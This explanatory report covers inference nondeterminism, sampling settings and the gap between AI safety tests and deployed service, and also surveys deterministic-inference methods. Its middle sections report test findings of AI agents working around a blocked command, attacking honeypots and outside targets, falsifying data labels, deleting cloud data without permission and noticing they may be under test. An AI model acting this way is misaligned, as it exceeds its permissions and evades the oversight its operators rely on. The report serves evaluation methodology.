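A limit on tokens or turns can lower a score by stopping an agent before it finishes. Devstral-Small solved 36.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a limit of 30 turns and 46.8 percent with a limit of 50. Raising the limit to 100 turns did not improve the score. These runs used greedy decoding for the first attempt and allowed up to three attempts per task, so the scores are not comparable with the model's single-attempt results.

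An agent that reaches its token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with a higher one. In the government exercise, Model E used up its tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench, a harder set of puzzles, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. In 55 percent of all its attempts, Model E wrote nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps, which suggests that it often used tokens without making progress. Model F more often gave up early. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several limits on a comparable model before the main test and setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

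Limits also affect the measured rate of unwanted behaviour, because a shorter run offers fewer chances for it. If the agent in the 100-decision example stopped after 30 decisions, 45 percent of runs at temperature 1 would contain the unwanted action, compared with 87 percent of full runs. A test with a tight limit would therefore understate the risk in a service that lets the agent run longer.

Reasoning effort is a setting on some models that controls how much reasoning they write before they answer or act. It can affect behavior without changing how tokens are sampled, because it changes the text before each action and therefore the probabilities of everything that follows. More reasoning might help a model identify a forbidden action, or it might use up the output limit before the model acts. A result at one level of effort is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the temperature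 and weights are the same.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Safety tests often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much the result depends on the seed and temperature. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The models had no tools, so the results cover single replies, not agent runs.

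The table gives the share of requests whose five replies at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

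Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent, but they did not steadily increase compliance. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0 percent of replies. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as help. Many of the label changes involved partial answers. Across the 20 replies to each request, 24.9 percent of requests received more than one label, but only 11.4 percent did when partial answers counted as refusals. Labels varied most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied on requests about self-harm.

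Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so differences at temperature zero must come from the inference stack or the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone would produce about 50 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 sets of identical replies, so most of that model's label changes probably reflect differences between replies.

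Larsen also tested how well one reply predicts the majority label among five, using Llama 3.1 and a different judge. The single reply's label matched the majority 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per request with greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. That may be enough to establish a model's usual response, but it is a poor way to find rare failures, because the majority label is still refusal when one reply in five complies. Larsen also notes that inconsistent refusals make a model easier to misuse through repeated requests.

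### The argument that greedy tests hide risk

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that safety tests based on a single deterministic output create an illusion of robustness. If the greedy reply to a prompt is harmless, such a test detects no risk, however likely a harmful reply is under sampling. The chance of at least one harmful reply grows with repeated draws, as in the 100-decision example. If each sampled reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a user who draws 16 independent replies has a 15 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

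Joshi and colleagues support this with results for seven open models on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the greedy reply was harmful on 3 percent of prompts, but at least one of eight sampled replies was harmful on 28 percent. The corresponding figures were 6 and 32 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 60 and 75 percent for Phi-2, an older small model. They calculate that a greedy test would miss from 20 percent (Phi-2) to 89 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) of the risk found by sampling eight replies. They conclude that hidden risk grows as models become more capable.

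The comparison uses eight sampled replies per prompt but only one greedy reply, so sampling has more opportunities to produce a harmful reply. If each of the prompts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill's 28 percent produced exactly one harmful reply in eight, the rate per reply would be 3.5 percent, almost the same as the greedy rate. The rate could be much higher if those prompts produced more than one. To show that sampling itself is riskier, the paper would need to compare one sampled reply with one greedy reply for each prompt.

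The trend with capability is also less alarming than it seems. Among the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the gap between the greedy and eight-reply rates is nearly constant, at 25 to 27 points. Greedy decoding misses a larger share of the risk because the greedy rate falls, and the eight-reply rate also falls, from 55 to 28 percent.

It is unclear whether the numbers are measurements. The caption to these results attributes the trend to "our simulations", and a caption to the paper's reasoning results refers to "simulated values". The numbers also conflict. The chance of at least one harmful reply cannot fall as the number of replies grows, yet one caption puts many models at 10 to 30 percent after 16 or 32 replies, while the table has six of the seven models above 30 percent after only eight.

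Even without these numbers, the 100-decision example shows that finding no misbehaviour under greedy decoding sets no useful limit on how often a sampled agent will misbehave. Greedy decoding can also overstate a risk when the harmful option is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Joshi and colleagues argue against the deterministic inference that Thinking Machines Lab advocates, although they accept it for debugging and audits. But their safety evidence concerns greedy decoding, which is a separate choice. Batch-invariant kernels make the logits repeatable, and a tester can still sample from them. A tester could draw a thousand replies, each with a different seed, find the rare harmful ones, and reproduce them exactly by reusing their seeds.

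## Settings used in tests and settings used in service

A test result applies most directly to a service that runs the model with the same settings, tools and safeguards, but developers often test under other conditions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model, lists the highest scores achieved at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. The company warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its tools and system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) may be different.

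### What six agent tests report

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing its safety tests. The table gives the conditions of six agent tests of Astra, taken from the launch page and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran the first four. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the supply-chain test, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran the last one. "Not given" means the test's description omits the setting. None of the six descriptions gives a temperature.

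| Test | Reasoning effort | Runs | Tools and environment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working around a blocked command | Maximum, for the rates quoted | Not given | Office-style tasks | Off, except the command blocker under test |
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser's JavaScript engine | Several levels | Five on each of 41 vulnerabilities | Standard development and debugging tools | Off |
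| Causing harm during workplace tasks | Not given | Not given | Email, web browsing and other workplace applications | With and without a confirmation policy |
| Simulated use of Codex inside OpenAI | Not given | One on each of 54,218 tasks | Production Codex software, with simulated tool responses | Not given |
| Supply-chain attacks | Not given | 499 and 500, under two wordings | Simulated by language models | Not given |
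| Falsifying data labels | Not given for this result | 10,000 baseline, 20,000 control | Simulated research task | Not given |

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. The other five descriptions identify the model only by name.

The missing settings could matter. In 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples at the xhigh effort setting and 50.6 percent at max, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. If effort changes how often the model suspects a test, it may also change how often the model misbehaves. Astra falsified labels in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 baseline runs, but without knowing the effort level of those runs, a reader can't tell whether that rate applies to a service running at a lower level.

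The wording of the task had a large effect in the institute's test, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A company that deploys the model writes its own instructions, so neither figure would necessarily apply to its agents.

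Incomplete reporting can also make two results hard to reconcile. OpenAI planted decoy targets (honeypots) near very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of the assigned target. According to the system card, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4 percent of the time at maximum effort. The figure on the launch page is 48.2 percent. The difference may come from different effort levels or different definitions of an attack, but the launch page includes no explanation.

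Seah and colleagues disclosed more about the sampling settings used in the joint exercise by government AI institutes. But they didn't name the models, so outside readers can't compare those settings with the ones customers get.

Outside testers often have early, temporary access to a model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It had API access for 10 business days and based its capability testing on five tasks. Apollo had access to Astra for three days. Testers with such access are evaluating a model before the provider has put it into full service.

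### Why evaluators choose these settings

Testers usually choose a low temperature so that they can repeat a result or replay a failure. Even temperature zero often doesn't make runs repeatable, because of the numerical differences described earlier, and it can also make the test less like the service. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude samples tokens randomly, typically with top-p at 0.99 or 0.999. With those settings, an agent can take some rare actions that it would never take under greedy decoding.

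A developer testing whether a model could carry out a dangerous attack needs to run it at high effort to see its best performance, because a weak attempt would create false reassurance. OpenAI describes even its own capability results as a lower bound, which better prompting or longer runs might exceed. For someone choosing a customer-service agent, a high-effort score may overstate performance, since the service will probably run at lower effort to save time and money.

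Reporting an agent's best score across effort levels adds a small upward bias. Suppose an agent performs equally well at five effort levels and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median for the coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.7 points above the true value on average.

More effort doesn't always give a better result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to high effort.

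Some test limits make a model look worse than it would in service. On a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent under the benchmark's 300-turn limit. OpenAI notes that customers who use maximum effort would not face this limit, and that the model scored 11.5 percent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. For another hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit, though it believes this made little difference.

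Evaluators switch off safeguards to find out what the model itself will do. If an outside filter blocks every harmful request, a test of the whole system can't show whether the model would have refused, or what would happen if someone got past the filter. Refusals can also hide a capability. On a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

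The system customers use can differ from the one that was tested. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench without production safeguards, but the version on general release refuses to write working exploits. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its additional production safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In service, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so a customer with such a task would usually not be using Opus 5.5.

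Some outside testers include this rerouting to a fallback, a second model that answers when the provider blocks the first. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* labels its result with the settings "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". OpenAI also used a fallback when it ran a health benchmark on Claude Fable 5.1, sending refused requests to Opus 5. Such a score is closer to what a customer receives, but it measures the two models combined.

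The workplace test shows how much a safeguard can change a comparison. OpenAI gives the deployed agent a confirmation policy that specifies when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in tasks designed to provoke one.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
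|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, the older model caused harm five and a half times as often as the newer one, but with the policy it did so less than three times as often. Testing the models without the policy would therefore exaggerate how much a user gains by switching to Astra. Users get the policy by default, and OpenAI states that nobody using Codex gets the version without it.

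A system prompt can have a similar effect. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt. An API test without a system prompt may therefore overstate the risk on the website but fairly represent the risk in an outside developer's product that adds no instructions.

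OpenAI simulated a Codex deployment to test models under conditions closer to ordinary use. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn in the production version of Codex. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to put down to chance.

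The simulation still didn't fully match service. Another language model produced the tool responses. OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair, and the judge picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, though several other models had generated that traffic. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

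### What users can set

Testers and users of a service can match each other's settings only if the provider offers the necessary controls. Those controls have been shifting from temperature to reasoning effort. According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the API for Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Testers therefore cannot run that model at temperature zero through the API. This prevents one mismatch between tests and service, but testers need repeated runs to find out how much the model's behaviour varies. Where a provider accepts a seed, the seed fixes only the random draw, so the numerical differences remain.

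Effort is easier to adjust. Developers can choose how much Claude Opus 5.5 reasons, but they can't switch its reasoning off. OpenAI tested Astra with no reasoning but has no current plans to offer that setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a program can change Astra's effort partway through a conversation, and the new level applies until the program changes it again. An agent run in service may therefore have no single effort level to compare with a test's.

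Opus 5.5 also has a feature called preserved thinking, which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic introduced it to make the model harder to copy, and it applies to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. It could interfere with experiments that restart an agent from an altered transcript to measure the effect of a single change.

Consumer products usually offer fewer controls than the API and may run a slightly different version under the same name. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different" from the version in its API, in Codex and in ChatGPT Work. Names in benchmark tables can also mislead. In OpenAI's comparison, the ExploitGym scores listed under Claude Fable come from Claude Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

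### Three server faults in 2025

A tester and a customer who request the same settings can still get different results because of faults in the provider's servers. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of them on September 17.

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. It runs the models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each type needs its own version of the serving software. The company aims for the same quality on all of them.

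The earliest fault was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. It affected about 0.8 percent of requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The peak on Bedrock was 0.18 percent, and the share on Vertex AI stayed below 0.0004 percent.

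Even a low rate of misrouted requests can affect many agent runs. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong type of server, about a third of 50-request runs would include at least one such request. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a consistently worse experience while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18.

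On August 25 a configuration mistake on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's API caused another fault. An optimisation intended to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The account doesn't give the share of traffic affected.

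The remaining fault was in token selection and began with an attempt to fix an older bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the top token could then disagree, which removed it from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

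On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the account gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the mixed precision, and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that affected another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. This operation should have made mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token.

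This bug was more serious than a rounding flip at a near tie, where the two candidates are about equally good. It was also very hard to reproduce, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester who ran prompts at a different batch size from the live service might never have seen it.

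Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported similar problems with that model. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's account doesn't state what share of traffic this bug affected either. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some more calculations to FP32. It warned that the correct version might include a slightly different set of tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few users might need to adjust their top-p setting.

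### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check the change, and releases it to a small group first. These checks did not catch the faults in time. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a line of broken code may see the error message, correct the code, and still pass the benchmark.

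Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations. At the routing error's original rate, a benchmark of single-request tasks would have lost only 0.8 percentage points even if every misrouted request had failed. When the error peaked at 16 percent of requests, a drop in success from 80 to 70 percent on those requests would have lowered the total score by 1.6 points. Either change could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between runs.

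A benchmark run on separate test servers would have missed the routing error, because the error was in how live requests reached the servers. Anthropic responded by promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

User reports were the main early evidence, but they were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by September 12, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

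### Changed defaults in Claude Code in 2026

A provider can also deliberately change an agent's behaviour without changing the weights or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that led users to complain that the agent had got worse. The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork (the company's agent for office work) and the company's toolkit for building agents.

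On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. They could change the setting, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that people with the Pro versions of Cowork and the desktop app couldn't change it. Anthropic made high effort the default again on April 7, and set the default for the newer Opus 4.7 higher still, at xhigh.

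The next change, on March 26, affected Claude Code's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save time when a user returned after more than an hour, Anthropic decided to remove the older reasoning once, but a bug removed it again on every later turn. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and sometimes chose odd tools. The bug deleted part of the text that the model needed, whereas the numerical effects of prefix caching leave the prompt unchanged. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

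On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

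None of these changes affected the API, so a tester who had rerun Opus 4.6 there with the same prompts and effort would have had no reason to see a decline, even while Claude Code users were working with a weaker agent. Anthropic's own evaluations and everyday use also failed to reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the memory bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

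## Making inference repeatable, and what it costs

One of the 2025 faults in Claude's servers was hard to reproduce partly because it appeared only at certain batch sizes. An operator who controls the serving software can make logits independent of batch size, so that a request gets the same logits however busy the server is. This usually slows inference, and every method leaves some sources of variation.

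### One order of addition for every batch

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For normalisation, the kernel divides every vector among the cores in the same way, even if some cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, it always uses the same tile size and splits the sums in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's published kernels never split a matrix sum across cores.

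Attention needs more care because servers process long prompts in chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang, describes an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens. The attention kernel adds up each prompt in pieces of 2,048 tokens, and the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally, the first chunk holds the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. If the first prompt had a different length, the cut would move and the order of addition would change. The deterministic mode therefore cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

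With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions in the Feynman test matched. LMSYS ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per prompt. The ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode repeated the same output across all trials of each prompt. Batch-invariant kernels prevent other requests from affecting the result, but changing the GPU type or software version can still change it.

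### How much slower it is

A kernel with a fixed order of operations can't switch to the fastest method for each batch size. For one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM-42* measured a peak of 527 trillion operations per second with NVIDIA's standard library and 194 trillion with a batch-invariant kernel. The table shows the effect on whole workloads, with throughput losses converted into running time. The vLLM figure comes from *CoRun*.

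| Deterministic system | Measured by | Models | Time for the same work (ordinary mode = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's original version | The lab, as quoted by LMSYS | Not given | 1.62 |
| SGLang, 2025 | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | 1.24 to 1.55 |
| SGLang, 2025 | *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 to 1.56 |
| vLLM, 2026 | *CoRun* | Three large models | Up to 3.8 |

The models, hardware and workloads differ, so the table is not a fair comparison of SGLang and vLLM. But in *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same type of GPU and also found that SGLang's deterministic mode generated text faster than vLLM's.

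The slowdown affects every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable output. *LLM-42* reports a test in which SGLang produced 931 tokens per second across 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

### SGLang and vLLM in late 2026

Both programs let the operator choose an attention backend, a set of kernels that computes attention. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode supports FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 (the default) and Triton. Prefix caching works with the last two but not with FlashInfer. In Patodiya's test, agent requests took three times as long without caching.

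vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel processors, whereas vLLM previously required an H100 or newer. FlashAttention and Triton are among the backends that support it. The developers have tested it on a long list of models, including several mixtures of experts.

Qin and colleagues checked both modes by comparing complete sets of logits bit for bit. They varied the batch, how the server divided the prompt into chunks, and whether the opening text came from the cache. They also compared the logits from generating a reply one token at a time with those from processing the same reply as part of a prompt. The table shows how many pairs matched.

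| Model | Deterministic mode and backend | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Generated or processed as prompt (of 384) | Cached opening (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM, either backend | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
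| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

A mismatch in the logits can leave every token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But the results show that a deterministic mode may work for one model and not another. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. In some of Gemma 3's layers, attention covers only a window of recent text. Whether FlashAttention 3 applies that window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, so another user's long request can change which kernel runs.

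The comparison between generated and prompt text matters for agents because a server may discard an agent's cached replies to free memory, then have to process them again as part of the prompt. With SGLang's Triton backend, this would almost always change the logits, even on Llama, so the results of a repeated run could depend on what was still in the cache.

Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, which matched on all 784 comparisons for each of seven models. It uses the same kernels whatever the load, and it reuses cached text only after checking that every earlier token matches. They wrote a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change the logits, assuming that the kernels, the compiler and some connecting code behave as specified. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, and the engine is 14,000. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant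 mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. As Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that returned zero for every logit would be deterministic. Similarly, none of these remedies would remove the extra token that Ollama added to prompts.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result in any slot of a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. *CoRun* uses this to avoid most of the slow kernels. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to 256 slots with dummy requests at every generation step. It also stops attention from splitting its sums during generation and fixes the order in which GPUs combine their results. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

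The method suits large test runs, which keep most of the slots full. When only one request was active, padding the batch beyond 64 slots made *CoRun* slower than batch-invariant kernels. Prompts also have to queue. The evidence for *CoRun*'s determinism is largely a mathematical argument, because the experiment used only 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each. Many differences appear later than that, and in the Feynman test the first came at token 103.

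*LLM-42* instead generates tokens with the ordinary kernels. After every 32 or 64 tokens, the same model checks them by recomputing them in one fixed-size pass. If all the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If one differs, the server keeps the checked version of that token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, because rounding differences left in the cache could change later tokens.

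Only requests that need determinism go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, *LLM-42* produced 911 tokens per second when one of them needed determinism, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. Even when every request needed it, *LLM-42* was faster than SGLang's mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower on the other. Checking more tokens at a time takes less work per token but wastes more when one differs. In one test, the server recomputed about 7 percent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 percent when it checked 256. *CoRun* describes a related system, MarginGate, that saves work by checking only where the top candidates are close enough for rounding to change the choice.

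Both *CoRun* and *LLM-42* remove the effect of other users' requests on a given server. Neither makes two types of GPU agree.

### Computing in higher precision

Smaller rounding errors also make outputs more repeatable, even if the order of addition varies. Computing everything in FP32 reduces these errors, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights of the model's matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged across batch sizes and GPU configurations, compared with more than 90 percent in BF16 on MATH500.

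LayerCast saves memory but little time compared with full FP32. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that it writes a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix to memory, and the processor then reads that copy. The speed of text generation depends mostly on how fast the processor can read the weights, and LayerCast makes it read as much data as full FP32 does.

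Higher precision makes flips rarer, but only bit-identical arithmetic would eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1 percent of positions and below 0.001 at about 0.01 percent, so errors a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips.

### Different numbers and types of GPU

When two GPUs share a model, combining their partial results takes only one addition, so the order doesn't matter. With more than two, the order can vary and change the result. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet work on more than two GPUs. vLLM now fixes the order, so a run on four GPUs can match another run on four. It may still differ from a run on eight, because dividing the model differently changes which numbers each GPU adds first.

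*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this with a fixed tree of additions. To sum eight parts, for example, the kernels always add neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and then the last two. With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree, and with four, each computes one of the first pairs. The grouping is the same in both cases, so the result is too. The method covers matrix multiplications and the sums between GPUs.

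Getting identical results across GPU types is harder because the tensor cores in each NVIDIA generation round differently internally, in ways NVIDIA does not document. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, avoids tensor cores. It multiplies matrices in FP32 on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits, where a published standard determines every bit of the result. It also chooses kernels by matrix size alone, whereas other software often tries several options on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such trials on an A100, an L40S and an H100, the same option was fastest on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

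ReproFuse's matrix multiplications were bit-identical on the three GPUs in all seven test cases, while LayerCast's never matched across all three. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. In ordinary BF16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, this happened for at most 0.51 percent of problems. With ReproFuse, only one problem diverged across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and its final answer did not change.

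That one difference came from the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse does not replace. The A100 and the L40S gave bit-identical results at 98.4 percent of positions, but each matched the H100 at only 9.6 percent. So when an H100 is compared with either of the other GPUs, the text matches because the remaining differences are usually too small to change a token, as with LayerCast. ReproFuse ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it converts the weights inside the processor and reads half as much data from memory.

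Cooper and colleagues also traced some divergence to the prompt rather than to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and up to 37.6 percent of problems seemed to diverge between GPUs. They held the date constant for their reported results.

### Replaying a run at temperature 1

None of these methods requires greedy decoding, since a seed can make random sampling repeatable too. Each request needs its own seed, because if the server draws random numbers for the whole batch at once, one user's numbers can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. *CoRun* therefore keeps a separate random state for each request.

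SGLang's deterministic mode uses a different calculation that gives the same probabilities as an ordinary draw. From the seed, it computes a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token at each step, converts it into noise, and picks the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} - \ln(-\ln u_i)$$

In the earlier example, the logits are 2.0, 1.9 and 0 at temperature 1. If the seed gives *u* values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are 1.81, 2.27 and 0.67, so the server picks the second token. With another seed, it might pick the first. Over many seeds, the three tokens come up 49.0, 44.4 and 6.6 percent of the time, matching their softmax probabilities.

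A tester who has repeatable logits, the exact prompts and the seed of every request can replay the model's part of a temperature-1 run token for token. Inference can therefore be repeatable and still produce the rare outputs that greedy decoding misses. LMSYS used seeded sampling in reinforcement learning, which needs varied answers, and two separate training runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

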